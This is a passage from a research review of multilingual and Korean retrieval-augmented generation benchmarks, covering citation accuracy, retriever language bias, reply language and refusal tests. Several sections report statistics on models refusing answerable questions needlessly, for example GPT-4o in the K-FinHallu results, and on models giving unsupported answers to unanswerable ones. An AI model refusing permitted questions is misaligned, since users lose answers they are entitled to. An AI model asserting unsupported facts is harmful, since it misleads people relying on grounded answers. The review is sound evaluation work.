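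They also tested a second translation program. The average quality score of the Korean passages was almost the same as with Google Translate (0.554 and 0.555), but the average drop in citation accuracy grew from 12.4 points to 17.6. The choice of translator therefore affects citation accuracy in ways the quality score does not capture. For Arabic, the second program's score was far lower than Google's, and Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 26.4%.

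However, poor translation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Ki and colleagues repeated the main experiment with English questions from MIRACL, the Korean translations scored higher for quality (0.741), but the drop was larger (18 to 22 points).

The evidence for a mismatch effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that models prefer English to Korean. In *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about the search step. A crossed design, with professional translations in both directions, would be a better test.

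### Irrelevant English passages

All the passages in the main experiment were relevant to the question. Ki and colleagues also tested whether models would cite an irrelevant English passage instead of a relevant one in another language. They used 231 English questions from MIRACL, each with one relevant passage and one irrelevant passage that was often on a similar topic.

Four of the six models cited 2 to 4 percentage points less accurately when the relevant passage was in Korean and the irrelevant one in English than when both were in English. Gemma-3-27B, for example, fell from 94.4% to 90.5%, or nine more errors in 231 questions. The other two models improved by less than a point. Ki and colleagues conclude that models often cite irrelevant English passages over relevant ones in other languages, but for Korean this happened in only a small share of cases.

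One of their examples also shows how hard it is to rule out translation as a cause. Asked how long the Omo River is, a model cited an English passage about the rivers that join to form it, instead of the relevant passage, which gives 760 kilometres. The Korean translation of the relevant passage states the length clearly, but it begins by translating the river's "course" as 과정, which normally means a process.

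The models rejected irrelevant passages more easily when those passages were in Korean. All six did better when the relevant passage was in English and the irrelevant one in Korean than when both were in English, and Qwen-3-8B improved by 13 points.

With questions in languages other than English, by contrast, models were generally least accurate when the relevant passage was in English and the irrelevant one was in the language of the question. Staff in Seoul who ask in Korean about an English manual should therefore watch for citations to Korean documents that cover the same subject but don't support the answer.

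### Why CReSt shows no general gap

In CReSt, five of the ten models cited better in Korean and five in English. This is compatible with the drop that Ki and colleagues measured, because each question in CReSt is in the same language as all its passages, so no passage has the advantage of being the one that matches the question's language.

Ki and colleagues' data show the same thing when the question and all the passages are in one language. The six models averaged 74.4% in Korean and 74.2% in English. The largest difference was 5 points, for Qwen-3-8B, which did better in Korean. The Korean and English statements are not translations of each other, so the comparison is not exact, but the result agrees with CReSt's.

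Tests of newer models also fit this explanation, though none gives a separate result for citations in Korean. In *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines*, Choi, George and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on general-knowledge questions in nine languages, including Japanese. The question and the passages were always in the same language. For each question, they divided the number of sources cited in both the English answer and the other-language answer by the number cited in either. This overlap averaged 77% to 79%, and no language was consistently worse. The overlap doesn't show whether the citations are right, and two English runs would probably not overlap completely either.

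Citations were less precise when the questions and evidence were in different languages. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave models English questions and had them search for evidence in twelve languages, including Korean. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's citation precision was 85.8% with the original English evidence, 79.6% when the evidence was spread across the twelve languages, and 70.8% when all the evidence for each question was in a single language.

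Part of this fall occurs because the model's searches also found less of the evidence. The averages include Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, so the fall for Korean alone could be smaller. GPT-5.4 produced the translations, and experts rated them above 4 out of 5 on average in every language, so poor translation is a less likely cause here than in Ki and colleagues' experiment.

CReSt is therefore more relevant to a housing office whose questions and documents are all in Korean. Ki and colleagues' main experiment is closer to the case of a foreign resident who asks in English and gets a mix of English guides and Korean statutes.

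### RAGTIME and its optimism

TREC, a long-running series of public tests of search systems, added a multilingual RAG test called RAGTIME in 2025. Its collection has about a million news articles in each of Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Systems received requests in English and wrote English reports that cited the articles. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem, as long as systems include reasonable checks.

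The scores from human assessors are less encouraging. The assessors counted a sentence as supported only if every article it cited fully supported it. On short multilingual reports, the best system reached 64.3%. The automatic judge, based on Llama 3 70B, gave much higher scores. Its highest, 96.1%, went to a system that the assessors scored at 55.9%.

The assessors' scores may be somewhat too low because an error in distributing the work left GPT-5 mini, a strict grader, with about a third of the judgments. Even so, a reader who checks the citations in these reports will probably find many sentences that the cited articles do not fully support.

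Most teams cited more articles in English than in any other language, although the collection has equal numbers in each. The English articles may have been more useful or easier to find, so this does not show that the teams' models preferred English. One team's long reports cited about seven articles in each of the four languages, so an even mix is possible.

RAGTIME shows that systems can cite sources in several languages without falling behind those that use only English. The best multilingual system had a larger share of its sentences supported than the best English-only one, which had 53.0%, although different teams entered the two tasks. Whether this is encouraging for Korean depends on whether the checks work as well on Korean sources. That is uncertain, because the models that Son and colleagues tested as judges in 2024 missed most of the errors planted in Korean answers. The RAGTIME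 organisers planned to replace Arabic with Spanish in 2026, which still leaves Korean untested.

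## What happens when the question, the documents and the answer are in different languages?

Korean users often need evidence that exists only in English. Suppose a technician in Seoul asks in Korean how often a lift's brakes need inspection. The company's files contain hundreds of Korean maintenance notes, but only the manufacturer's English manual gives the interval. A good system finds the English passage and answers in Korean with the interval it gives.

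The search may return only Korean notes, the model may overlook the English passage it receives, or it may find the right interval but reply in English. All three count as wrong answers in a single accuracy figure, although each needs a different fix. Here is an invented result for 100 such questions.

| Step | Questions that pass | Questions lost | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search returns the English passage | 70 | 30 | Evidence not found |
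| The model takes the right fact from it | 56 | 14 | Evidence not used |
| The model states the fact in Korean | 42 | 14 | Right answer in the wrong language |

The final score of 42% is the product of the three success rates, 70%, 80% and 75%. A model can sometimes make up for a failed search by answering from memory, but such an answer is ungrounded. If the model receives only the Korean notes, it should refuse. A test like CReSt would mark that refusal correct, but the technician would not get an answer that the company has on file.

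### One space for two languages

Most of the studies that include Korean use a retriever called BGE-M3. It turns every question and passage, in any language, into a list of 1,024 numbers. If *q* is the list for a question and *d* the list for a passage, the match between them is

*s*(*q*, *d*) = *q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*₁₀₂₄*d*₁₀₂₄

and the passages with the highest scores come first. Training adjusts the numbers so that a question scores highly with passages that answer it. Ideally, a Korean question would score the same with an English passage as with its Korean translation.

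In practice, the numbers reflect the language of a text as well as its meaning, probably because texts in one language share words and script, and because many training examples pair a question with a passage in the same language. As a simplified example, suppose a text gets a bonus of 0.10 when it is in the same language as the question. The English manual scores 0.80 for meaning and gets no bonus. A Korean note about brake repairs scores 0.72 for meaning and 0.82 with the bonus. The note then ranks above the manual, although only the manual answers the question.

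### What a Korean question retrieves

Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, searched Wikipedia in 13 languages with the same 2,827 MKQA questions as Chirkova and colleagues. They counted how many of the passages that BGE-M3 returned were in each language.

| | English passages | Korean passages | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 44.1% | 1.6% | 54.3% |
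| Korean questions | 23.1% | 17.4% | 59.6% |
| Share of the whole collection | 19.0% | 1.2% | 79.8% |

The Korean questions returned Korean passages 14 times as often as expected from their share of the collection, and English passages only 1.2 times as often. English passages still outnumbered Korean ones in the results, but this doesn't show a preference for English, because the collection has about 16 times as many English passages.

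The Korean and English questions are translations of each other, so the same passages answer both. But asking in Korean instead of English cut the share of English passages retrieved almost in half and raised the share of Korean ones elevenfold. Because MKQA was first written in English, many of the English passages that were no longer retrieved were probably useful.

Park and Lee also measured how far passages rise in the ranking after translation. For one Korean question about when slavery ended in the British Caribbean, an English passage with the answer, 1834, ranked 34th. After a program translated the passage into Korean, it ranked second.

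They score these changes by adding up the places that all translated passages gain, dividing by the most those passages could have gained, and multiplying by 100. The slavery passage gained 32 of a possible 33 places. For Korean questions, the average score was 41.2 when they translated the foreign passages into Korean, 43.5 into English and 34.4 into Chinese. They conclude that retrievers give English an advantage even over the language of the question.

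This conclusion is weak for Korean, because the score counts only the passages that rise and ignores those that fall. Shuffling 50 foreign passages at random would give an average score of 34 rather than 0. Korean is 7 points above that chance level and English 9. Which language scores higher also depends on the translator. In a check with GPT-4o mini on 100 questions, covering only the top ten passages, Korean scored 47.2 and English 42.6. A bad translation can also raise a score. One Japanese baseball passage rose from 31st to fifth after the translator reduced it to "Changing the line-up" repeated over and over.

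Park and colleagues later warned that built-in features of the data can dominate such preference scores. The simple counts of retrieved passages are better evidence, and they suggest BGE-M3 favours the language of the question.

### Arabic and English documents

This effect is hard to measure on Wikipedia because the English edition contains more material. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by using two collections from the United Arab Emirates, one of laws and one of travel information. Every document existed in both Arabic and English, and the researchers kept one version of each, chosen at random. A program then wrote questions about the documents, also in a randomly chosen language.

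They tested BGE-M3 and another retriever, Multilingual-E5-Large. The table shows how often at least one of the first 20 passages contained the answer.

| Question and document | Laws, BGE-M3 | Laws, E5 | Travel, BGE-M3 | Travel, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic question, Arabic document | 92% | 88% | 93% | 90% |
| Arabic question, English document | 89% | 51% | 91% | 55% |
| English question, Arabic document | 56% | 41% | 79% | 64% |
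| English question, English document | 86% | 88% | 93% | 95% |

Amiraz and colleagues summarise the drop in performance across languages as 30–50%, which fits their results with E5 much better than those with BGE-M3. With E5, the accuracy of the final answers fell from 68% to 30% on the laws and from 86% to 50% on travel. With BGE-M3, it fell from 68% to 49% on the laws and from 84% to 75% on travel.

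BGE-M3 found English documents for Arabic questions almost as well as it found Arabic documents, but it often missed Arabic documents when the question was in English. If the same pattern held for Korean, BGE-M3 would search the technician's English manual almost as well as a Korean one, but it would often miss the relevant Korean statutes when a foreign resident asked about them in English.

To find the cause, Amiraz and colleagues restricted each search to the language of the document that held the answer. The retrievers then did about equally well in all four combinations. They could match an Arabic question to an English passage, but they were bad at ranking Arabic and English passages against each other. Similarly, when the search in the simplified example covers only English files, no passage gets the 0.10 bonus and the manual comes first.

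In real use, it is not known in advance which language the answer will be in, so one approach tested was to retrieve ten passages from each language. This improved overall retrieval by 3 to 5% for BGE-M3 and by about 20% for E5, with no significant loss when the question and document were in the same language. It is harder to apply when there are many languages, or when one language has few documents.

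These results come from Arabic and do not show what happens in Korean. Both languages use their own scripts and have far less web text than English, but a retriever may have learned one better than the other. The experiment would be easy to repeat with any set of official documents that exists in both Korean and English.

### Choosing five passages out of fifty

Even if the search finds the right passage, the reranker may discard it. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with 13 languages, including Korean. BGE-M3 fetched 50 passages for each MKQA question, and a reranker kept five. On average, more than half of the passages it kept were in English or the language of the question.

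They then sorted the 50 passages by language, took up to five from each group, and had the model answer separately from each group. Each question received the score of its best answer. From here on, scores that are not percentages are character 3-gram recall, so the Korean and English figures are not directly comparable.

| Model and language | Reranker's five passages | Best language group |
|---|---|---|
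| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 25.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 26.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 70.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 65.4 | 76.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the 50 passages often include useful evidence that the reranker fails to pick. The Korean gains of 12 to 16 points make this plausible, but they overstate what a better reranker could achieve, because a model gets several attempts and only the answer that best matches the stored one counts. If a model made five independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 41% of the time.

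Searching in more than one language can still help in ordinary use. When Chirkova and colleagues let Command-R-35B search both the English and the Korean Wikipedia for the Korean MKQA questions, it scored 38.4, compared with 32.2 using English alone and 31.5 using Korean alone. On questions written by Korean speakers, adding English barely changed the score, which went from 40.8 to 40.0. The benefit of searching in a second language therefore depends on what people ask. A system for questions about Korean housing rules may gain nothing from English documents, while the lift technician needs them.

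### Can models read the foreign passage?

Park and Lee tested what happens after retrieval by asking all questions in Korean and giving models the same retrieved passages in different languages.

| Model | Passages in their original languages | All passages in English | All passages in Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 40.6 | 38.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2 | 26.5 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 22.9 | 49.4 |
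| Phi-4 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 49.3 |

Every model did much better with Korean passages than with English ones, although most of the Korean passages were machine translations. But the test gives almost no credit for a correct answer in English, so a low score could mean that the model misread the English passages or that it understood them and replied in English. With Korean passages, the four models scored within a point of one another, which is surprising for such different models. The scores may depend mainly on whether the passages contain the answer's exact spelling, since a reply that repeats enough of the passage gets full marks.

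Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025), in *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave each model no passage, one passage in the question's language, or one passage in another language. Every passage contained the answer, so search errors could not affect the result. They separately counted answers that were correct but in the wrong language.

The Korean figures below come from GMMLU-Open, a set of translated exam questions without the answer options. The foreign-language passages were in randomly chosen languages, not only English.

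| Model | No passage | Korean passage | Foreign passage, right in Korean | Foreign passage, right in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8% | 43.6% | 21.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 43.7% | 28.3% | 7.4% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 12.4% | 25.7% | 16.6% | 11.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 13.2% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 6.7% |

When only Korean answers are counted, a foreign-language passage raised Llama's accuracy only from 18.8% to 21.1%. Including correct answers in other languages brings the total to 28.6%, still 15 points below the result with a Korean passage. For Aya and Gemma, this total is higher than the result with a Korean passage, so the language of the answer could explain the entire gap between foreign and Korean passages.

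Part of Llama's remaining gap may come from spelling, because only an exact match counts as correct. For example, a model can copy the name of the god Marduk from a Korean passage, but with an English passage it has to transliterate the name as either 마르두크 or 마르둑. Qi and colleagues found such errors when they checked Spanish and Chinese answers from another dataset by hand.

The Korean and foreign passages may also have been paired with different sets of questions. Only 1,725 of the 4,136 exam questions had a suitable Korean passage, while 4,097 had a foreign one. Questions that Korean Wikipedia covers could well be easier to answer in Korean.

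The best evidence that models can read foreign passages comes from the same exam questions with the answer options restored. The model then only has to write the letter of its choice, so neither spelling nor the language of the answer matters.

| Model | No passage | Korean passage | Foreign passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.3% | 47.1% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.4% | 70.7% | 69.2% |
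| Aya Expanse 8B | 58.8% | 64.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.7% | 72.6% | 71.9% |

Llama's 22-point gap disappears, and no other model differs by more than 1.5 points. These small models could therefore get the necessary information from foreign-language passages about as well as from Korean ones. This does not prove that they read both equally well, because the options make it easier to use a passage that a model only half understands. Qi and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is writing the answer in the right language.

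Answering from a single correct passage is an easy case, so Qi and colleagues added three wrong passages on related topics to one correct passage in a foreign language. On MKQA, Qwen's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 49.6% when the wrong passages were in the question's language and to 53.8% when they were in other languages. Aya's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 47.0% and 47.7%, respectively. These averages cover 24 languages and count correct answers in any language.

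Wrong passages therefore harmed answers more than a difference in language did. When a biased search returns Korean notes in place of the English manual, the model doesn't get the manual, and the notes can also mislead it. Ki and colleagues also found that models often cited passages in the question's language more accurately than passages in other languages.

### Combining two languages

Some questions need facts from more than one document. The technician might ask whether the company inspects its brakes as often as the manufacturer requires, which takes both a Korean maintenance record and the English manual. *XRAG* (Liu, Trenous and colleagues, 2025) tested questions like this with news articles from 2024. For each question, the model receives the two articles it needs and six others on related topics. The languages are English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic, so these results, too,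 only suggest what might happen in Korean.

In one part of the test, half the articles were in English and half in the language of the question. Liu and colleagues then changed the material to English step by step. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose as follows.

| Material in English | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Half of the articles | 57.6% |
| Also the question and answer | 58.3% |
| Also both articles that hold the answer | 61.2% |
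| Everything | 61.6% |

The largest gain came from putting the two necessary articles in the same language. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning across languages is the main challenge in this setting, rather than writing in a language other than English. Qi and colleagues' questions needed only one fact from one passage, which may explain why their results seem to contradict this. A model may read each passage well and still have trouble connecting them, for example when the same person or event has a different name in each.

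However, the effect is small. A gain of 2.9 points is about 35 of 1,200 questions, and GPT-4o got more than a third wrong even with everything in English, so the difficulty of the questions mattered far more than the mix of languages.

### Right answers in the wrong language

Even a correct answer in English may be useless to someone who asked in Korean. Chirkova and colleagues tested how instructions affect the language of the reply. The table shows their results for Korean MKQA questions with English passages. SOLAR-10.7B is an English-centred model from Upstage, the company behind CReSt.

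| Instruction | Command-R, replies in Korean | Command-R, score | SOLAR, replies in Korean | SOLAR, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In English, no mention of language | 54.3% | 23.8 | 21.1% | 17.3 |
| In English, "same language as the question" | 67.8% | 24.8 | 51.9% | 17.7 |
| In English, "answer in Korean" | 96.8% | 29.8 | 83.4% | 19.5 |
| In Korean, no mention of language | 98.3% | 30.0 | 2.8% | 17.9 |
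| In Korean, "answer in Korean" | 100% | 33.7 | 69.3% | 18.6 |

Command-R replied in Korean 94.2% of the time when it was given the instruction in the first row and no passages. The English passages therefore caused most of its English replies. Naming Korean in the instruction worked much better than asking for "the same language as the question", perhaps because most of the input was in English.

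Writing the instruction in Korean helped Command-R but not SOLAR, which replied in Korean only 2.8% of the time when the instruction didn't also name the language. Scores in ONERULER were also lower with Korean instructions. An English instruction that says "answer in Korean" is therefore a reasonable starting point.

Having some documents in the user's language may also help. All five models in XRAG, which date from 2024, sometimes replied in English when every article was in English, but they rarely did so when half of the articles were in the question's language.

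Better instructions, including one to write names in Korean script, raised Command-R's score in Korean from 23.8 to 33.9 with the same passages. Giving it the right passages added about ten more points, so the language of the answer and the failures of the search each lowered the score by about that much.

The remaining 27-point gap between Korean and English is partly due to evidence the model did not use and partly due to the scoring method. Only someone who reads Korean and checks the replies could tell how much each contributes.

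## What do Korean-only tests show about newer models?

A Korean-only test can show how reliable a model is in Korean, but not whether it is more reliable in English. If a model answers half of the unanswerable Korean questions, a housing office in Seoul has good reason to worry, but the model might do the same in English. A near-perfect Korean score is an exception because it leaves little room for a higher English score. A model that refuses 98% of unanswerable Korean questions could score at most two percentage points higher in English on equally hard material.

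Korean-only tests also avoid translated questions. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, points out that many such questions are little help in assessing models trained mainly on Korean.

### When the missing answer is obvious

Kim, Yeen and colleagues at LG AI Research (2025) built *Ko-LongRAG*, a test of long Korean inputs, without using a retriever. They had a model label Korean Wikipedia articles by field, main concept and keyword, then grouped the articles by field. GPT-4o wrote questions from one or two articles, and other articles from the same group served as distractors. One question asks which of two Spanish awards pays more, where one article gives a prize of 50,000 euros and the other 125,000. Three annotators checked every item and kept only those that all three accepted.

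The test has 300 questions about single articles, with an average input of 2,915 tokens, and 300 questions, most of which require two articles, with an average input of 14,092 tokens. In each half, 50 questions are unanswerable because they are irrelevant to the articles. LG avoided pairing these questions with related articles, which might happen to contain the answer. The instructions are in Korean and include a Korean sentence to use when refusing.

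| Model | One article: correct | One article: refused when unanswerable | Two articles: correct | Two articles: refused when unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 93.6% | 100% | 88.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 95.6% | 100% | 68.0% | 100% |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 92.4% | 100% | 72.8% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.0% | 76% | 56.8% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.4% | 98% | 2.4% | 94% |

OpenAI's o1 had the best average score, and LG's own EXAONE 3.5 32B was the best open model. o1 refused all 100 unanswerable questions, so its true failure rate on questions like these is probably below 3%, and it could do almost no better in English. But these questions are easy. GPT-4o refused only a third of the unanswerable questions in the Korean half of CReSt, where the passages nearly answer the question.

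When given two articles, Qwen2.5-3B refused 94% of the unanswerable questions but got only 2.4% of the answerable ones right, so it may have been refusing almost everything. The published scores don't separate needless refusals from wrong answers. LG also cut out the middle of long inputs for models with short input limits, such as Gemma 2. If the cut removed the article containing the answer, a proper refusal would count as a mistake.

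Ko-LongRAG also offers some reassurance about model judges. EXAONE 3.5 32B averaged 85.3 when GPT-4o marked its answers and 85.2 when people did, and for the other two models checked, the two averages differed by half a point or less. But these were short factual answers, which are much easier to mark than the long ones in which judges missed planted errors.

### Finding statements that a document does not support

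*K-HALU* (Seo and Lim, 2025) tests whether models can tell supported statements from unsupported ones. Each of the 2,170 items has a Korean news, magazine or book text and five statements about it. Half the items ask for the statements that the text supports, and half ask for those it doesn't. In 40% of the items, two or three statements are correct choices, and the model has to find all of them to get the point.

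GPT-4o scored about 79% and GPT-4 Turbo about 73%. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it also wrote the statements. Five small open models from 2023 and 2024 averaged only 29%, but Seo and Lim scored them differently. Instead of having a model write its choices, they calculated how predictable it found each statement:

*P*(*x*) = (1/|*x*|) × Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *S*, *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

Here *S* is the text with its date and the instruction, *x* is a statement, and |*x*| is its length in tokens. If an item had two correct choices, the program picked the two statements with the highest values.

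This method is poorly suited to finding unsupported statements, because a statement that fits the text is usually more predictable, even when the instruction asks for one that doesn't fit. LG's EXAONE 3.0 answered correctly on 54.6% of the items that asked for supported statements but on only 11.3% of those that asked for unsupported ones, below the 16% expected from random picks. Seo and Lim suggest that training biased the models towards supported statements, but the scoring method could produce the same pattern even in a model that recognises unsupported ones.

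The open models also did badly when they had to write their choices. The best, Mistral NeMo, reached 27.7% with three worked examples and written reasoning. These small models really did perform worse than GPT-4, but the scores of 11% are weak evidence that they couldn't detect unsupported text.

GPT-4 Turbo found every unsupported statement in 96.3% of the items that had three, but in only 60.4% of the items that had one. The items with one are more like a RAG answer that has one error among several correct facts.

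### Judging replies in financial conversations

Users often ask several questions in a row, and a later question may depend on an earlier answer. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a test of such conversations, built from documents by South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service and Consumer Agency. GPT-4o played both the customer and the assistant, and people reviewed the results. Each question comes with ten passages. For unanswerable questions, all ten are on a similar topic but lack the answer.

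The researchers, from KAIST and KakaoBank, then made 404 faulty versions of the conversations and kept 404 correct ones. They classified replies by whether the passages and the earlier conversation contained the answer.

| Is the answer there? | What the reply does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Conflicts with the passages or an earlier reply | Contradictory |
| Yes | Adds a claim without support | Unverifiable |
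| Yes | Misses the point of the question | Irrelevance |
| Yes | Refuses | False refusal |
| No | Answers anyway | False acceptance |
| No | Refuses | True refusal, the correct behaviour |

Twelve models acted as detectors. Each received a conversation, its passages and the latest reply, and classified the reply as a correct answer, a faulty answer, a needless refusal or a justified refusal. For seven of the models, the table shows what share of each kind they classified correctly.

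| Detector | Correct answers | Faulty answers | Needless refusals | Justified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 81.0% | 90.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.0% | 81.5% | 76.9% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.6% | 79.5% | 80.8% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 64.2% | 9.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.9% | 55.1% | 65.4% | 59.6% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 72.7% | 51.4% | 0% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.6% | 68.2% | 0% | 94.2% |

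The percentages correspond to 52 refusals of each kind. A detector that labelled every refusal justified would get 52 of the 104 right, while EXAONE and Llama each got 49, so their 94% on justified refusals doesn't show that they can tell the two kinds apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of these models, with 71 right.

In Cho and colleagues' results, justified refusals were the hardest category for GPT-5 and both Gemini models but the easiest for EXAONE and Llama-3.3-70B. Even with both kinds of refusal combined, refusals were the weakest area for only eight of the twelve models. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that justified refusal was the weakest area for all the models.

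GPT-5 correctly identified only 18 of the 52 justified refusals. A tester who used it to mark refusals could therefore greatly overstate how often a model refuses needlessly in Korean.

Faulty replies were also hard to catch when they gave a fact from the passages that answered a different question. One question is about when the monitoring of preparations for a new fund-valuation rule begins, and the faulty reply gives the date the rule takes effect. GPT-5 detected 82% of the irrelevant replies by GPT-4o but only 41% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tended to use nearby facts in this way. In the question about moving house, giving the 15-day deadline for foreigners would be the same kind of error.

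Training helped more than using a larger model. Cho and colleagues trained the small Qwen3-8B on 2,624 Korean examples, each with a short explanation of whether the passages contained the answer and whether the reply was right. Its overall accuracy rose from 68.8% to 89.6%, ahead of GPT-5's 85.5%. When trained without the explanations, it reached 82.2%. The training and test documents came from different institutions, but the same procedure produced the errors in both, so the model may have learned some patterns specific to that procedure.

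### Detecting an unsupported answer and withholding one

A model that detects another model's unsupported answers may still give such answers itself. In a simpler test with only two labels, faulty or not, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 30 of 39 answers to unanswerable questions. When it had to write the replies, it answered 44 of 52 such questions. A model checking for errors is given a finished reply and told to look for faults, but a model writing a reply has to refrain from answering without either.

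For the second result, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote new replies for all 404 correct conversations. The detection scores imply that 352 of these were answerable and 52 were not, which gives the following rates.

| Model | Unanswerable: refused | Answerable: refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38 of 52 (73%) | 186 of 352 (53%) | 0.54 | −0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 of 52 (15%) | 3 of 352 (1%) | 1.37 | 1.70 |

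GPT-4o refused more than half of the questions it could have answered, while Gemini answered almost everything. Other kinds of error were rare, with 14 for GPT-4o and 21 for Gemini, so the models differed mostly in how readily they refused. Gemini also appears better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but its *d′*, which measures this ability, depends heavily on three needless refusals.

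A keyword search identified the refusals and may have counted some answers that ended with a caveat, which would overstate GPT-4o's over-refusal rate. Even so, GPT-4o refused far more readily on this test than in the Korean half of CReSt. Its *c* differed by 1.2 between these two Korean tests, but by less than 0.1 between the Korean and English halves of CReSt. A low refusal rate on one Korean test is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in a Korean bank's chatbot.

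Cho and colleagues also report on a live financial RAG service. Human assessors flagged 960 of its 2,265 replies for errors, and experts examined 434 of these. They confirmed that 224 were contradictory, unsupported or had another fault covered by the test's categories. If the examined replies were typical of the flagged ones, about 22% of all replies had such a fault.

| Fault | Replies |
|---|---|
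| Unverifiable claim | 82 |
| Answer to an unanswerable question | 65 |
| Contradiction | 45 |
| Irrelevant reply | 21 |
| Needless refusal | 11 |

Unsupported answers to unanswerable questions were about six times as common as needless refusals. The figures don't include how many questions were answerable, so they can't be used to calculate refusal accuracy or an over-refusal rate. For this service, though, a general instruction to refuse less would probably have led to even more unsupported answers.

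### Questions whose answers change

An answer can match its passage and still be out of date. On 3 December 2026, Upstage released two free Korean tests of whether models give current information. 김 (2026) reports in *업스테이지, AI 정보 최신성 검증하는 한국어 벤치마크 2종 공개* (ZDNet Korea) that one of them, Ko-FreshQA, has 3,550 questions on ten subjects, including politics, the economy and sport, with 550 for development and 3,000 for a public ranking. Labels record how quickly each answer changes, how many steps of reasoning it needs and whether the question contains a false assumption. Upstage plans to recheck every answer once a year.

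Ko-RealtimeQA takes new questions each month, starting with June 2026, from the government's policy news site. It scores a model's answers without search separately from its use of search results. Suppose the government raised the fine for late move-in reports last month. Without search, a model would probably give the old amount. With search, it might find both an old article and the new announcement, and would have to use the newer one.

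If a model scores 30% without search and 75% with it, search is clearly helping, but the 25% of answers it still gets wrong could come from a failed search, an outdated passage or a misread one. Saving the retrieved passages would help separate these causes. Monthly questions also reduce the risk of memorisation, which Muhamed and colleagues identify as a weakness of fixed refusal tests.

As Upstage has described them, neither test scores citations or includes a set of questions that the supplied passages cannot answer. Questions with false assumptions are similar to unanswerable ones, but a passage may well support a correction. For example, the best reply to "Why did Korea abolish move-in reports?" is that it didn't. *업스테이지, AI 한국어 답변 ‘최신성’ 평가한다…벤치마크 2종 공개* (김 and 차, 2026), a Herald Business report, gives no model scores.

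### Why strong Korean does not settle the matter

Recent models do very well on general tests in Korean. *Constructing Korean Benchmark Suite for Reliable Evaluation of Foundation Models* presents six tests from Seoul National University with 9,396 items in total. Some are translations that experts reviewed and adapted, some are new Korean material, and some combine both. 서 (2026) reports the best scores in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*, an October report on the news site iNews24.

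| Area | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.12% |
| Harder science | GPT-5.5 | 97.77% |
| Mathematics | GPT-5.5 | 96.29% |
| Common sense | Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.37% |
| Literary context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.76% |
| Understanding emotions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.23 points |
| Following instructions | Gemma 4 31B | 85.02% |

If the leading models fail at Korean RAG, these scores make it unlikely that the cause is an inability to understand ordinary Korean. But the science, common-sense and literature tests always include a correct option, and the mathematics problems all have an answer, so a model gains nothing by declining to answer and can even raise its score by always guessing. These tests also provide no retrieved passages to cite. Of the six tests, the instruction-following test is closest to what RAG requires, because a model must follow instructions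 to refuse with a set sentence or cite by number. GPT-5.5 scored 81.09% on it and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.55%, well below their best results on the other tests.

A Korean test by SK Telecom gives more direct evidence that a model's general ability can differ from its ability to refuse when it should. The test has 836 multiple-choice questions on manufacturing, each with six possible answers and an option to abstain. For 166 questions, abstaining is correct because the question has a false assumption, lacks necessary information or is ambiguous. The company's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives separate F1 scores for answering and abstaining, both of which fall when a model abstains needlessly.

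| Model | Answering | Abstaining | Overall | Overall, with a false document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 76.9% | 61.1% | 69.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 80.6% | 54.2% | 67.4% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 77.4% | 51.7% | 64.5% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 78.6% | 49.1% | 63.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 76.4% | 37.6% | 57.0% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 74.0% | 36.1% | 55.0% | 39.7% |

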